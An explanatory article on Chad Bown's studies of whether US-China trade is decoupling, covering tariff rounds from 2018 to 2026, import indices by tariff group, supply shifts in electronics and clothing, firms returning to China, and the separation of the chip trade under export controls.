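# Chad Bown on whether the US and China are decoupling

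## What does Bown mean by decoupling, and how does he measure it?

Decoupling is a lasting fall in how much two economies trade with or depend on each other. The United States and China have raised tariffs (taxes on imports) against each other since 2018, and how much they have decoupled depends a good deal on what one measures. Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a think tank in Washington, has tracked the change since the first tariffs. He published the study "Four years into the trade war, are the US and China decoupling?" in October 2022 and returned to the question in July 2026 with data from a second round of much higher tariffs.

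Bown joined PIIE in April 2016, after teaching at Brandeis University and working at the World Bank. He was a senior economist on the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 2010–11, and he took leave to serve as chief economist of the State Department from January 2024 to January 2025, according to a biography from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). He has therefore worked in one of the administrations whose tariffs he measures. Bown's *Curriculum Vita* (2026) lists *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), a book he wrote with the journalist Soumaya Keynes, his former co-host on the podcast *Trade Talks*.

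His question goes back to an essay he wrote with Douglas Irwin, a historian of trade policy at Dartmouth College. In *Trump's Assault on the Global Trading System*, Bown and Irwin (2019) warned that the Trump administration was "bent on severing, not fixing, the relationship" with China, and that a separation would force other countries to choose between rival trade blocs. In that essay, decoupling was something the administration was trying to do. By 2022 Bown was asking whether it had happened, and he looked at trade between the two countries to find out. His 2026 paper, *How did Trump's 2025 trade war affect the decoupling of US–China supply chains?*, asks more broadly whether the foreign supply chains that serve American buyers are still decoupling from China, and where new ones are forming. Trade between the two countries can fall while those supply chains still depend on China, since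 a Vietnamese factory can take over an order from a Chinese one and go on buying Chinese parts. The measure used below is direct imports, meaning goods that US customs records as originating in China, whatever parts they contain.

### The tariffs from 2018 to late 2026

Before the trade war, the average US tariff on Chinese goods was about 3 percent, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods was 8 percent. In March 2018 the Trump administration published the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US respond to foreign trade practices it judges unfair. The administration accused China of forcing American firms to hand over technology. Bown (2021) dates each wave of the resulting Section 301 tariffs in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement*. The US put a 25 percent tariff on $34 billion of imports from China on July 6, 2018, and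 on another $16 billion on August 23. In September it added a 10 percent tariff on a list of goods it valued at $200 billion, and in June 2019 it raised that rate to 25 percent. A 15 percent tariff on $101 billion more took effect on September 1, 2019. The administration also planned tariffs on another $151 billion of imports, mostly toys and consumer electronics, but Trump postponed them to spare Christmas shoppers and then dropped them.

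China retaliated each time, mainly against farm goods and seafood such as soybeans, pork and lobster. It could not match US tariffs dollar for dollar, because in 2017 it bought only $155 billion of American goods while the US bought $504 billion of Chinese goods. China also cut its average tariff on the rest of the world from 8 to 6 percent, which put American exporters at an even greater disadvantage to their competitors. By January 2021, each side's average tariff on the other was roughly 20 percent, and the new duties covered more than half of the trade between them.

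A truce had come a year earlier. Under the "phase one" agreement, which the two governments signed in January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than 2017 levels would have implied. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026) breaks the sum down into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. Each side also halved the tariffs it had imposed in September 2019 and left most of the others alone. Bown found that China's goods purchases in 2020 fell more than 40 percent short of the target, and he did not think the pandemic explained all of it. PIIE's verdict after two years was harsher: as Lee, in *US-China trade 'becoming less directly interdependent' amid decoupling despite 'misleading' data*, reports, the institute concluded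 that China had bought none of the extra $200 billion. (The 40 percent is a shortfall against the whole target, which included the 2017 baseline, so the two findings are compatible.)

President Biden kept the tariffs, and in 2024 his administration raised them by a further 25 to 100 percentage points on some goods. It also tightened export controls, the government limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. Then came Trump's second term. The Congressional Research Service's approximate averages, in percent, show how quickly rates moved:

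| Date | US tariff on Chinese goods | Chinese tariff on US goods | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.7 | 8 | Before the trade war |
| 2019 | 19 | 21 | First-term tariffs and retaliation |
| March 2025 | 39 | 21 | New 20 percent US tariff over fentanyl |
| April 2025 | 164 | 146 | Peak of the escalation |
| May 2025 | 49 | 31 | 90-day truce |
| November 2025 | 39 | 31 | US halves the fentanyl tariff; truce extended a year |
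| February 2026 | 34 | 31 | Temporary 10 percent US tariff after a court defeat |
| July 2026 | 36.5 | 31 | 12.5 percent US tariff over forced labor |

Trump had based his 2025 tariffs on China largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held that this law gives a president no authority to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The administration then used a provision that allows a tariff for 150 days. When that tariff expired on July 24, it turned to Section 301 again, against 60 economies. The rates are 10 percent for countries with laws against forced labor and 12.5 percent for those without, including China, according to Talking Logistics' *The Trump Tariffs Strike Back*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Beijing condemned the new duties but held off on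 retaliation, according to Xu (2026), in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*.

In the autumn of 2026, there were plans both to cut and to raise tariffs. After a summit in Washington in September, each government listed about $30 billion of imports on which it proposed to cut tariffs. Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games* (2026) notes that the American list consists mostly of toys and household goods, and that the timing of the cuts remained unclear. In November USTR (2026), the office of the US Trade Representative, found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce. It proposed a 20 percent tariff on most Chinese goods, which would be added to the 2018 duties but not to the forced-labor tariff. The Axios reporter Courtenay Brown (2026), in *Trump prepares new round of tariffs on China, other U.S. trading partners*, reports that officials set the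 rate to preserve the truce, that it could rise to 40 percent if talks collapse, and that the tariff could take effect as early as January. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) points out that the plan emerged within about a week of another meeting between Trump and Xi.

These averages differ from the rate importers actually pay. USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate* divides the duties customs collected by the value of the goods and gets 22.8 percent for Chinese imports in August 2026, compared with 36.5 percent in the table. Exemptions explain some of the difference. Weighting explains some too, because when a tariff is high enough to stop trade in a product, that product drops out of both the revenue and the imports, which lowers the collected rate. Bown avoids this in his averages by weighting each product by how much of it the exporting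 country sells to the rest of the world.

### Sorting imports by tariff

The 2018–19 tariffs put a steep new duty on some Chinese products, a mild one on others and none on the rest, so Bown could compare the products. He first sorts imports by the rate they faced once the phase one agreement was in force.

| Section 301 tariff | Imports from China in 2017 | Typical goods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | About $240 billion | Parts and materials for American manufacturers |
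| 7.5 percent | About $100 billion | Clothing, footwear |
| None | About $150 billion | Toys, consumer electronics |

The next step is to turn each group into an index. Bown sets the value of a group's imports just before the tariffs to 100, and every later figure is a percentage of that starting value:

index = 100 × (imports now ÷ imports just before the tariffs)

The index lets a group of imports worth $240 billion and a group worth $100 billion start from the same point on a chart. Bown computes the same index for American imports of the same products from the rest of the world. If the line for China falls while the other line rises, American buyers are getting the goods elsewhere. If both lines fall together, demand has probably dropped, and the tariff on China may have played no part.

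He also compares the lines with the earlier trend, because imports can fall below that trend even when the index stays at 100. If imports of a product had been growing by 5 percent a year before the tariffs, four more years at that pace would have brought the index to about 122. A reading of 100 would then mean that imports were 18 percent below trend.

The 2022 study's figures, here and later, come from press reports. Daily Maverick's *US-China trade decoupling seems all but assured* reports that imports from China in the 25 percent group had fallen 22 percent below their level before the trade war, while imports of the same products from the rest of the world had risen 34 percent. Dividing the index for China (78) by the index for the rest of the world (134) gives 0.58, so imports from China had fallen 42 percent relative to imports from elsewhere. Imports from China that faced no new tariff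 had grown by 50 percent.

Total trade hides all of this. ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Trade Stayed Robust in 2022. Will That Last?* reports that goods trade between the two countries reached a record $690.6 billion in 2022. PIIE called the figure misleading, though some commentators took it to mean that decoupling had not begun. The figure is in dollars, so inflation raises it even when the same number of containers arrives. Imports from China made up $536.8 billion of the total, only about 6.5 percent more than in 2017 despite five years of rising prices, while Daily Maverick puts the growth of imports from everywhere else at 38 percent since the trade war began. China's share of US goods imports fell from 22 percent to 18 percent.

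The pandemic also distorted the total. According to a Federal Reserve (2024) note, American demand rose exceptionally for goods the country tends to buy from China, such as laptops and furniture. That shift in purchases raises total imports from China even if no buyer has moved an order back there, and it can keep the total up while trade in industrial parts shrinks.

### From a description to a cause

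The tariff groups differ in more than their tariffs, because Washington did not choose the products at random. Bown infers from the handling of the last list that officials first taxed goods where they thought consumers would not notice, and more than 80 percent of the intermediate inputs the US buys from China ended up with the 25 percent rate. The goods that escaped were largely the ones households rushed to buy in 2020 and 2021. The gap between the 78 for heavily taxed goods and the 150 for untaxed ones therefore reflects both the tariff and a boom in home electronics. The comparison with other suppliers of the same products is sounder, since a fall in American demand for, say, machine parts should hurt Chinese and Mexican makers alike. Even that comparison can mislead, because each group contains thousands of products and demand can shift toward those in which China is strong.

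Bown's account of the tariffs gives more reasons for caution. Wooden cabinets from China, a $4 billion trade, belong to the 25 percent group, but in October 2019 the US also imposed antidumping duties (penalties for selling at unfairly low prices) of more than 100 percent on them, so we could learn little about Section 301 from a collapse in cabinet imports. Importers paid no extra tariff on some goods in the same group, because the government granted temporary exclusions that at some point covered 14 percent of the imports on the first list. Importers also probably rushed shipments in before some of the deadlines. If a starting value includes this stockpiling, the later fall looks larger than it was.

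Other things also changed after 2018. Companies may have left China because of its pandemic closures or because they feared further measures, and tariff schedules don't capture either motive. Bown allowed for other causes in 2022, when he called the pattern "partly the result of Donald Trump's trade war". Freund, Mattoo and colleagues (2023) tested the link more formally in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?*. Using US import data at the finest level of product detail for 2017 to 2022, they found that, in the products the US had taxed, China's exports grew significantly more slowly than those of other countries. They link the decline in China's share directly to the tariffs. Their results are good evidence that the tariffs caused much of the decline, whereas Bown's indices only describe where trade went.

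The 2025 tariffs make the sorting itself harder. In 2018 and 2019 the Section 301 tariffs applied only to China, so the rate on a Chinese product was roughly its disadvantage against the same product from Mexico or Vietnam. In 2025 the US taxed most of its other suppliers too. Orders should now depend on the tariff gap, the difference between the US tariff on a product from China and the tariff on the same product from another country. The November 2026 proposal shows how much this gap can differ from the headline rate. Vietnam would face a 20 percent tariff if it completes a trade deal. Leaving aside ordinary and sector-specific duties, a Chinese machine part from the 25 percent group would then face 45 percent, a gap of 25 points. A Chinese product not covered by the first trade war's tariffs would face 20 percent, the same as its Vietnamese rival, so the new tariff would give an American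 buyer no reason to switch.

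## Which trade between the US and China fell, and which did not?

Bown found in 2022 that US imports of Chinese goods under the 25 percent tariff had fallen 22 percent. That is an average over thousands of products, and imports of some fell much further. Lee, in *Trade war tariffs have collapsed US imports of Chinese IT hardware*, reports the study's figures for a group of IT hardware and consumer electronics that includes network servers, modems and routers. Since 2018, imports of these goods from China had dropped 62 percent, while imports from the rest of the world had risen 60 percent. China's share of these imports fell from 38 percent to 13 percent.

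Suppose that before the tariffs the US imported 100 units of these goods, 38 from China and 62 from elsewhere. A 62 percent fall leaves China with about 14 units, and a 60 percent rise takes the other suppliers to about 99, so China's share of the new total of about 114 is 13 percent. Other suppliers added about 37 units while China lost about 24, so American buyers more than replaced what they stopped buying from China. (The real figures are in dollars, so some of the growth is inflation.) Much of the business went to Mexico and Taiwan. But in his 2026 paper, Bown attributes much of the longer-term shift toward those two countries to demand for data center equipment, so their extra sales probably overstate how much business they took from China.

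Imports of furniture, clothing and footwear from China also declined, according to Daily Maverick. The fall in furniture is more striking because demand for it boomed during the pandemic. Clothing and footwear faced a tariff of only 7.5 percent, and China was already losing market share in both as its wages rose, so the tariff may have contributed little to their decline.

Tariffs didn't always reduce imports. US imports of Chinese exercise equipment and lithium batteries jumped despite the tariffs, and China held more than half of the US market for both, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's summary of the 2022 study. Americans wanted treadmills and electric cars, and China was the supplier with the capacity. China also remained the top supplier of LED lamps to the US under a 25 percent tariff, according to Rhodium Group's *Chain Reaction*, because its electronics factories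 are large and close to their parts suppliers. Rhodium found that industries clustered in this way were less likely to leave China.

### How trade could set a record in 2022

Trade could reach a record after four years of tariffs because untaxed imports grew by more than the most heavily taxed imports fell. Goods that came to face a 25 percent tariff accounted for $240 billion of imports in 2017. Bown found that these imports had fallen 22 percent by 2022, which would bring them to about $187 billion. Untaxed imports grew by half, which would take them from $150 billion to $225 billion. If imports taxed at 7.5 percent stayed at their 2017 value of $100 billion, the total would rise 4 percent, from $490 billion to $512 billion. This calculation is rough because the periods don't match exactly, but the result is close to the actual growth in imports from China between 2017 and 2022, which was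 roughly 6 percent.

The record and the fall are compatible because the US bought fewer industrial goods from China and more laptops, phones and toys. Laptops, monitors, phones, game consoles, toys and similar untaxed goods rose from 21 to 27 percent of everything the US imported from China. According to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, China's share of American imports of capital goods (machinery and equipment) roughly halved between 2017 and 2023, from about 31 to 16 percent, and its share of intermediate goods (materials and parts for other products) fell from about 14 to 9 percent.

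The record also came just as the boom was ending. Flatley (2023) noted in *What decoupling?* that trade was already slowing in late 2022, as American demand weakened and China struggled with its Covid restrictions. China's share of all US imports fell from 16.5 percent in 2022, according to China Daily, to about 14 percent a year later.

### Electronics moved in 2025, clothing did not

In 2025 US tariffs hit Chinese smartphones, laptops, monitors and game consoles for the first time. These were the goods that had kept the 2022 total up. Bown found that total US imports of these products, from all countries, "did not decline sharply". They held up because multinational firms had already set up suppliers in India and Vietnam and quickly switched to them. US imports of all goods from China fell by nearly a third that year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tariffs are sending some companies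 back to China* (2026).

The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Trump actually started to decouple America from China*, says that most of America's PCs now come from Vietnam, while two years earlier most came from China. The post uses a chart that Asia Times, in its copy of the post, credits to Bown. Southeast Asian countries replaced about two-thirds of the laptops the US had been importing from China, according to Babushahi's *India replaces China in US smartphone supply chain, captures 40% share*. For phones, Open Magazine's *India Replaces China as Major Smartphone Supplier to US, Captures 40% Share* reports that India took over about 40 percent of the American demand that China used to meet. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) calls Apple's iPhone assembly in India the clearest case. The US government helped by exempting Indian smartphones even from the extra tariff it put on India in August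 2025 over purchases of Russian oil.

The switch was quick because the factories were already there. A company that starts from nothing takes much longer. Alliance Consumer Group, a Texas firm that sells flashlights, began looking for factories outside China in 2023 and spent 18 months and millions of dollars buying equipment and certifying plants in Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. Import statistics don't show which suppliers a firm keeps in reserve, so the record imports of Chinese laptops and phones in 2022 were weaker evidence against decoupling than they seemed. Within three years, buyers of these products were able to leave China within months.

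Importers of clothing and footwear, by contrast, did not shift their supply chains in 2025. Bown suggests this was "in part perhaps" because US tariffs on these goods rose by similar amounts for China and its competitors, leaving too small a difference to cover the cost of moving.

### Why the tariff gap matters more than the tariff

Suppose a hypothetical product costs $100 from a Chinese factory and $108 from a Vietnamese one, including shipping.

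| US tariffs | Cost from China | Cost from Vietnam | Saved by buying from Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $108 | –$8 |
| China 25 percent, Vietnam 0 | $125 | $108 | $17 |
| China 30 percent, Vietnam 20 percent | $130 | $129.60 | $0.40 |

The tariff on China is higher in the last row than in the row above it, but there is almost no reason left to leave China. The tariff on China is now only 10 percentage points higher than the tariff on Vietnam, and Vietnam's higher price offsets nearly all of that difference.

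Moving also costs money, because the buyer has to find a new factory, pay for moulds and test the first batches. A firm that imports 200,000 units a year might spend $2 million on this. If the tariff is 25 percent on goods from China and 0 percent on goods from the new country, the firm saves $3.4 million a year and recovers its money in about seven months. If the tariffs are 30 and 20 percent, it saves $80,000 a year and needs 25 years. A sensible manager would not move in the second case, especially when the rates might change again next month.

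A firm that already has a Vietnamese supplier has paid most of these costs, so a modest tariff gap is enough to make it shift orders. That may be part of why electronics moved and clothing did not. Alfaro and Chor (2025), in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, found that in early 2025 American imports shifted toward countries facing lower additional tariffs, which also fits an explanation based on the gap. Still, this is Bown's tentative explanation for clothing. Another possible explanation is that the clothing orders that were easy to move left China long before 2025, since its share had been falling for years.

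### Are companies going back to China?

The gap between US tariffs on China and those on other countries shrank in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, and this could bring some orders back to China. Bown told The Wire China that spring that high tariffs on China were meant to push supply chains out for good, and that "all of that went away" with the ruling. He said the administration would have to find new legal authority to restore the gap. He also thought that the US had by then unwound the supply chains that were easy to unwind, and that the rest would be "really, really hard to break away from".

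The tariffs of July 2026 did little to widen the tariff gap between China and its rivals again. The rate was 12.5 percent for China and Vietnam, and 10 percent for Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Trump’s tariffs were supposed to boost American manufacturing*. The remaining gap comes largely from older duties that apply only to China, so it varies a lot by product. Lincicome (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs Push US Companies Back into China*, examined customs rulings and found no gap for flashlights, candles and ceramics, and almost none for sunglasses, wristwatches, glassware and vacuum flasks. Lincicome works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the tariffs.

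If tariffs on China settle near those on alternative countries, "we expect to see some companies returning to their Chinese suppliers", Mary Lovely, a colleague of Bown's at PIIE, said in the New York Times article reprinted by The Straits Times. Alliance, the flashlight company, has already done so. "We don't want to go back to China," its chief operations officer, Phil Laster, said, "but at the same time, we've got a business to run." Its Chinese manufacturer, Ningbo Bright Electric, had built a factory in Thailand at Alliance's request, but making a flashlight there costs up to 15 percent more than in China because materials and transport are more expensive. Chinese competitors also sell flashlights on Amazon for less than Alliance pays to ship its own to the US.

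Even an average gap between US tariffs on Chinese and Thai goods would barely have been enough to keep Alliance in Thailand. AsiaOne's *Companies left China to dodge tariffs. Now some are heading back* (2026) cites July estimates from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, that put the effective US tariff at about 20 percent for China, 13.4 percent for Indonesia, 6.1 percent for Vietnam and 4.5 percent for Thailand. At those rates, a flashlight that costs $100 to make in China and $115 in Thailand would cost an American importer about $120 from either country.

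AsiaOne describes several other returns:

- Target, the US retailer, has moved some orders back to Chinese suppliers, according to two people familiar with the matter.
- Shein, the Chinese fast-fashion company, is scaling back some of its operations in Vietnam.
- A maker of agricultural machinery that had shifted orders from a Chinese metal caster to India ran into problems there and came back.
- Jin Chaofeng, who exports outdoor furniture, closed a workshop he had opened in Ho Chi Minh City in 2024. He had been bringing in even screws and cup-holder moulds from China, and in the end the overall cost was "not much different".

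These cases are plausible but weak evidence of a trend. Neither AsiaOne nor Lovely knows of any hard data on how many orders have returned, and several of the accounts come from Chinese suppliers, who have an interest in saying that customers are coming back. Tariffs are also only one of the reasons given. Some firms complain about unreliable electricity in Southeast Asia or a lack of skilled workers, which would be problems at any tariff rate. A sales agent in Ningbo said her company had seen no increase in American orders. A seller of electric lockers is keeping about an eighth of her company's capacity in Vietnam in case tariffs on China spike again.

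Importers also have reasons to keep moving orders out of China. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The costs of the Trump administration’s tariffs diverge for countries and industries* (2026) reports that the average tariff on Chinese goods was still nearly 23 percent in April. That tariff and the risk of another political crisis give many importers an incentive to look elsewhere. Experts quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *After US-China tariff deal, will orders shift away from Vietnam?* (2026) expect that the planned US and Chinese tariff cuts could send some short-term orders back to China, mainly for goods that compete on price, but they don't think the cuts are broad enough to undo Vietnam's advantage. I expect returns to be concentrated in products like flashlights, where the gap is zero and China is much cheaper, and to be rare in laptops and phones, where firms have already paid for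 factories elsewhere.

### China buys less from the US

US goods exports to China have also changed, though more slowly at first. They reached $153.8 billion in 2022, only 1.6 percent more than the year before and well below inflation. In March 2023 Bown and his PIIE colleague Yilin Wang argued that China was beginning to shift its purchases away from the US. Lee reports that they thought each government feared the other would suddenly cut off trade in the name of security, and was diversifying before this could happen. US limits on sales of chipmaking equipment gave China another reason to diversify.

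The clearest fall was in aircraft. China bought $18.22 billion of American aircraft, engines and parts in 2018 but only $5.53 billion in 2022, according to South China Morning Post's *How China-US tensions are affecting American aircraft exports*. PIIE, quoted in Firstpost's *US aircraft exports to China nosedive amid deteriorating relations*, blamed geopolitics. It said China may have hesitated to depend on Boeing after Western governments cut Russian airlines off from parts and services following the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That can't explain the whole drop, because sales had already fallen to $4.71 billion in 2021. China had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and then the pandemic stopped most air travel.

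The effect of the 2025 tariffs is easier to see. According to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Exports to China in 2025 Lowest Since 2009*, monthly US exports to China fell from $11.5 billion in March to $6.6 billion in May, then rose to $9.4 billion in June, after the two sides agreed to a truce. Over the whole year, goods exports fell 25.8 percent.

In March 2026, Bown estimated that without Trump's trade wars, China would have bought nearly 60 percent more from the US in 2025, or about $90 billion more. This estimate probably includes services, such as the tuition that Chinese students pay to American universities, although *Trump's tariff wars reshaped US-China trade* describes the shortfall as one in goods. The two figures imply actual sales of a little over $150 billion, but goods exports from March to June averaged only $8.9 billion a month, or about $107 billion a year.

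The press report gives Bown's result without his method, and the result depends heavily on what one thinks China would have bought in a world without the tariffs. A common approach is to take exports from before the trade war and let them grow as fast as China's imports from everyone else. If the US had sold China $100 of goods in 2017 and China's other imports had since grown by 40 percent, the benchmark would be $140, and actual sales of $90 would count as a shortfall of $50. (These numbers are invented too.)

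This approach assumes that the US would have kept its share of the Chinese market. That is doubtful for aircraft, since China now builds its own passenger jet, and for advanced chips, whose export the US restricts. The approach also assumes that the trade war did not affect China's imports from other countries. But when China replaces American soybeans with Brazilian ones, those imports rise, which raises the benchmark. Both problems would make the shortfall look too large. If Bown used a different method, he still had to decide how much of its share the US would have kept.

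The $90 billion shortfall also includes much more than the losses of 2025. Goods exports fell 25.8 percent that year to about $107 billion, a drop of roughly $37 billion. Even if the new tariffs caused that entire drop, more than half of the shortfall would have other sources, mainly sales that the US had already lost since 2018 and growth that never happened.

Arita, Steinbach and Zhuang (2026) estimate in *A One-Year Retrospective Assessment of China’s 2025/26 Retaliatory Tariffs* that the tariffs China had imposed since March 2025 cost American farmers $14.9 billion in sales to China over one year. They used a statistical model that controls for changes in supply and demand in each country to isolate the tariffs' effect. The loss is almost $5 billion more than farmers lost in the first trade war, according to Reason's *Trump's Trade War Caused a $15 Billion Decline in U.S. Farm Sales*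 (2026).

US soybean sales to China fell by at least $9 billion, from more than $12 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, but the model's estimate of the tariffs' effect is only $6.8 billion. The two figures cover periods that differ by two months, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that comparing the two years without the controls would overstate the tariffs' effect by about a third.

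## Did the chip trade separate, and what does that mean for supply?

The chip trade between the US and China has partly separated, and both governments treat chips as a matter of national security. The US buys far fewer chips directly from China than it did before the tariffs, and it restricts sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese firms. But direct imports are a poorer measure of separation for chips than for furniture or flashlights, because most of the foreign chips Americans use arrive inside other products.

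### How a chip reaches the US

Making a chip takes several steps, often done by different companies in different countries. In *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (2024), Bown and Dan Wang, then a fellow at Yale Law School, describe who does each step.

| Step | What happens | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuit with specialized software | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple; software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA | Some role in design, weak in software |
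| Fabrication | A plant builds the circuit on a silicon wafer | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Large in older chips, years behind in advanced ones |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Workers cut the wafer into chips, test them and encase them | ASE, Amkor | Competitive |
| Equipment | Toolmakers supply the fabrication plants | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML, Tokyo Electron | Weak |

Intel and Samsung both design and make chips. Nvidia has no plants and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. A plant for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion, so few companies can afford one.

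Finished chips go to the companies that assemble phones, computers and dishwashers, often in Asia. When an iPhone arrives from China, US customs records the phone but not the chips inside it. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, estimates the value of these uncounted chips. The US uses about a quarter of the world's chips, which would have been worth $156 billion in 2024. American plants make about a tenth of world output, or a little over $60 billion, and imports recorded as chips add $40 billion. The remaining $50 billion or so must enter inside other goods. The true figure is probably higher, because many of the imported chips are American-made chips returning from packaging plants abroad, and the calculation counts those twice.

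Packaging also makes it harder to tell where chips were fabricated. Malaysia supplied 24 percent of US chip imports in 2024, second only to Taiwan, although it fabricates few chips.

### Imports from China fell by half

In 2022 Bown found that other countries had more than replaced the servers and routers that Americans stopped buying from China. They had not fully replaced the chips, most of which were low-end, as Lee reports. Bown and Wang say the volume of chip imports from China fell by roughly half in the three years after the 25 percent tariff took effect in summer 2018.

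Cheap chips are hard to replace because a new supplier may need a new fabrication plant, and the chips earn too little to justify building one. TSMC and Samsung would rather make more advanced and profitable chips, according to *Technological electronics from China to the US fell by more than 60%* (WTO Center, 2022), a summary of the 2022 study. Yet a car maker can't ship a car that lacks a one-dollar chip. In 2021 a shortage stopped some car production in the US and Germany. Bown and Wang blame the pandemic for much of the shortage, but they think the tariff made it worse for American buyers. Chinese companies also made it worse by hoarding chips in response to US export controls.

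Imports from China have stayed low since then. In *U.S. to Hit Chinese Chips With New Tariffs in 2027*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Du (2025) reports that they fell from $3.88 billion in 2018 to $2.09 billion in 2024, and that China's share of US chip imports fell from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. Du gives no source for these figures, but China's share in 2024 was also about 4 percent in the UN trade data that Miller uses. The UN figure for the value of these imports is lower, at $1.5 billion, perhaps because the two sources define chips differently.

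Du's figures imply that US chip imports from all other countries rose from about $34 billion to $44 billion. That increase is six times what China lost, but it doesn't show that American buyers replaced the Chinese chips, because dollar values don't measure how many chips were bought. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025) reports that mature chips, which come from older manufacturing processes, made up 88 percent of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40 percent of their value. The average advanced chip therefore cost about 11 times as much as the average mature one, so a modest number of processors from Taiwan can more than offset the lost import value of many Chinese chips.

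By number of chips, China was still the largest source of US imports in 2024, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025). Chinese chips are also common in the products American firms sell. In a Commerce Department survey, products that brought in 66 percent of respondents' revenue contained or probably contained at least one, as Tom's Hardware reports. (One chip per product is a low bar, so the survey shows how widespread Chinese chips are and not how hard they would be to replace.)

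China's position in these chips is also getting stronger. Its share of the market for one common range of mature chips rose from 18 percent in 2020 to 31.5 percent in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. China had 30 percent of world capacity for older chips in 2023, twice Taiwan's share, according to a Federal Reserve note (2025). It had no capacity for the most advanced chips, while Taiwan had 52 percent. So although the US has cut its direct spending on Chinese chips, it still depends on cheap ones.

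### Tariffs limit what the US buys, export controls limit what it sells

The Section 301 tariff on Chinese chips is now 50 percent, twice the original rate. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative added a second Section 301 duty, initially set at zero. It will rise on June 23, 2027, to a rate that the office must announce at least 30 days in advance, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* describes the delay as a source of leverage for Trump if the truce with China breaks down. The delay also gives importers 18 months to look for other suppliers, although that is a short time to build a chip plant.

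These duties apply only to chips imported on their own, so they don't cover the Chinese chips inside phones and washing machines. Miller suggests taxing imported devices according to the Chinese chips they contain. Such a tariff would cover far more of the trade, but importers would need to know who made every chip in a product.

In May 2019 the Trump administration used export controls to bar American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, without a license. Officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's 5G networks to spy. In *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China*, Bown (2020) explains that this first attempt failed because the US supplied only 5 percent of China's chip imports, so Huawei bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead. American firms lost sales of phone chips that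 posed no threat to any network.

In 2020 the administration barred foreign chipmakers from using American equipment or design software to make chips for Huawei. TSMC and Samsung could keep Huawei as a customer only if they found other tools, which was hard because three California companies held more than 40 percent of the equipment market and three US-based firms supplied about 85 percent of the software. By November Huawei was trying to sell part of its phone business, which Bown took as a sign that the policy had some effect. In December the administration added SMIC, a major Chinese foundry, to its list of restricted companies.

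The controls hurt American suppliers too. By the summer of 2020, the equipment makers' association had counted $17 million in lost sales to firms unrelated to Huawei, which is very little in an industry where one machine can cost $120 million. The suppliers worried more that foreign customers would see American technology as unreliable and redesign their plants to avoid it. Japan's threat in 2019 to restrict exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed had a similar effect. Japan never cut off the supply, but a Korean company was reportedly making etching gas by 2020.

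At first, the threat of controls increased trade, as China stockpiled American chips and equipment in 2020. These purchases came closer to the phase one targets than China's purchases of other goods did. That year's exports alone could therefore give the false impression that the two chip industries were growing closer. Bown also points out that one part of the US administration was demanding that China buy more chips while another was blocking sales to the companies most likely to want them.

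On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration went beyond targeting individual companies and restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but not to older chips. A year later it tightened the rules, partly because Nvidia and Intel had designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar restrictions on equipment in 2023. Otherwise, Chinese firms could have bought the machines there.

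China was still the top destination for US chip exports in 2024, according to Silverado. Export figures also understate how much American firms sell there, because an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to China isn't counted in them. The US recorded a little over $11 billion of chip exports to China and Hong Kong in 2023. Yet Bown and Wang calculate from company reports that China accounts for roughly 30 percent of sales at Intel, Broadcom and Nvidia, and half or more at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm.

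The second Trump administration has allowed some restricted sales in return for a share of the revenue. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, according to CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*.

A 25 percent tariff on certain advanced computing chips, which took effect on January 15, 2026, has a similar result. Trump imposed it under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and several other uses. As a result, few chips that stay in the country are likely to face the tariff. But the market research firm TrendForce reports that the administration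 requires AI chips going from Taiwan to China to pass through the US for testing, which makes them subject to the tariff. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. For these chips, the import tariff works as a charge on sales to China. Trump has left open the possibility of a broader chip tariff later.

### Did servers leave China, or did data centers grow?

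Taiwan and Mexico sell the US far more technology than they did before the trade war. Bown attributes much of this longer-term shift to AI data centers, "not strictly decoupling supply chains with China".

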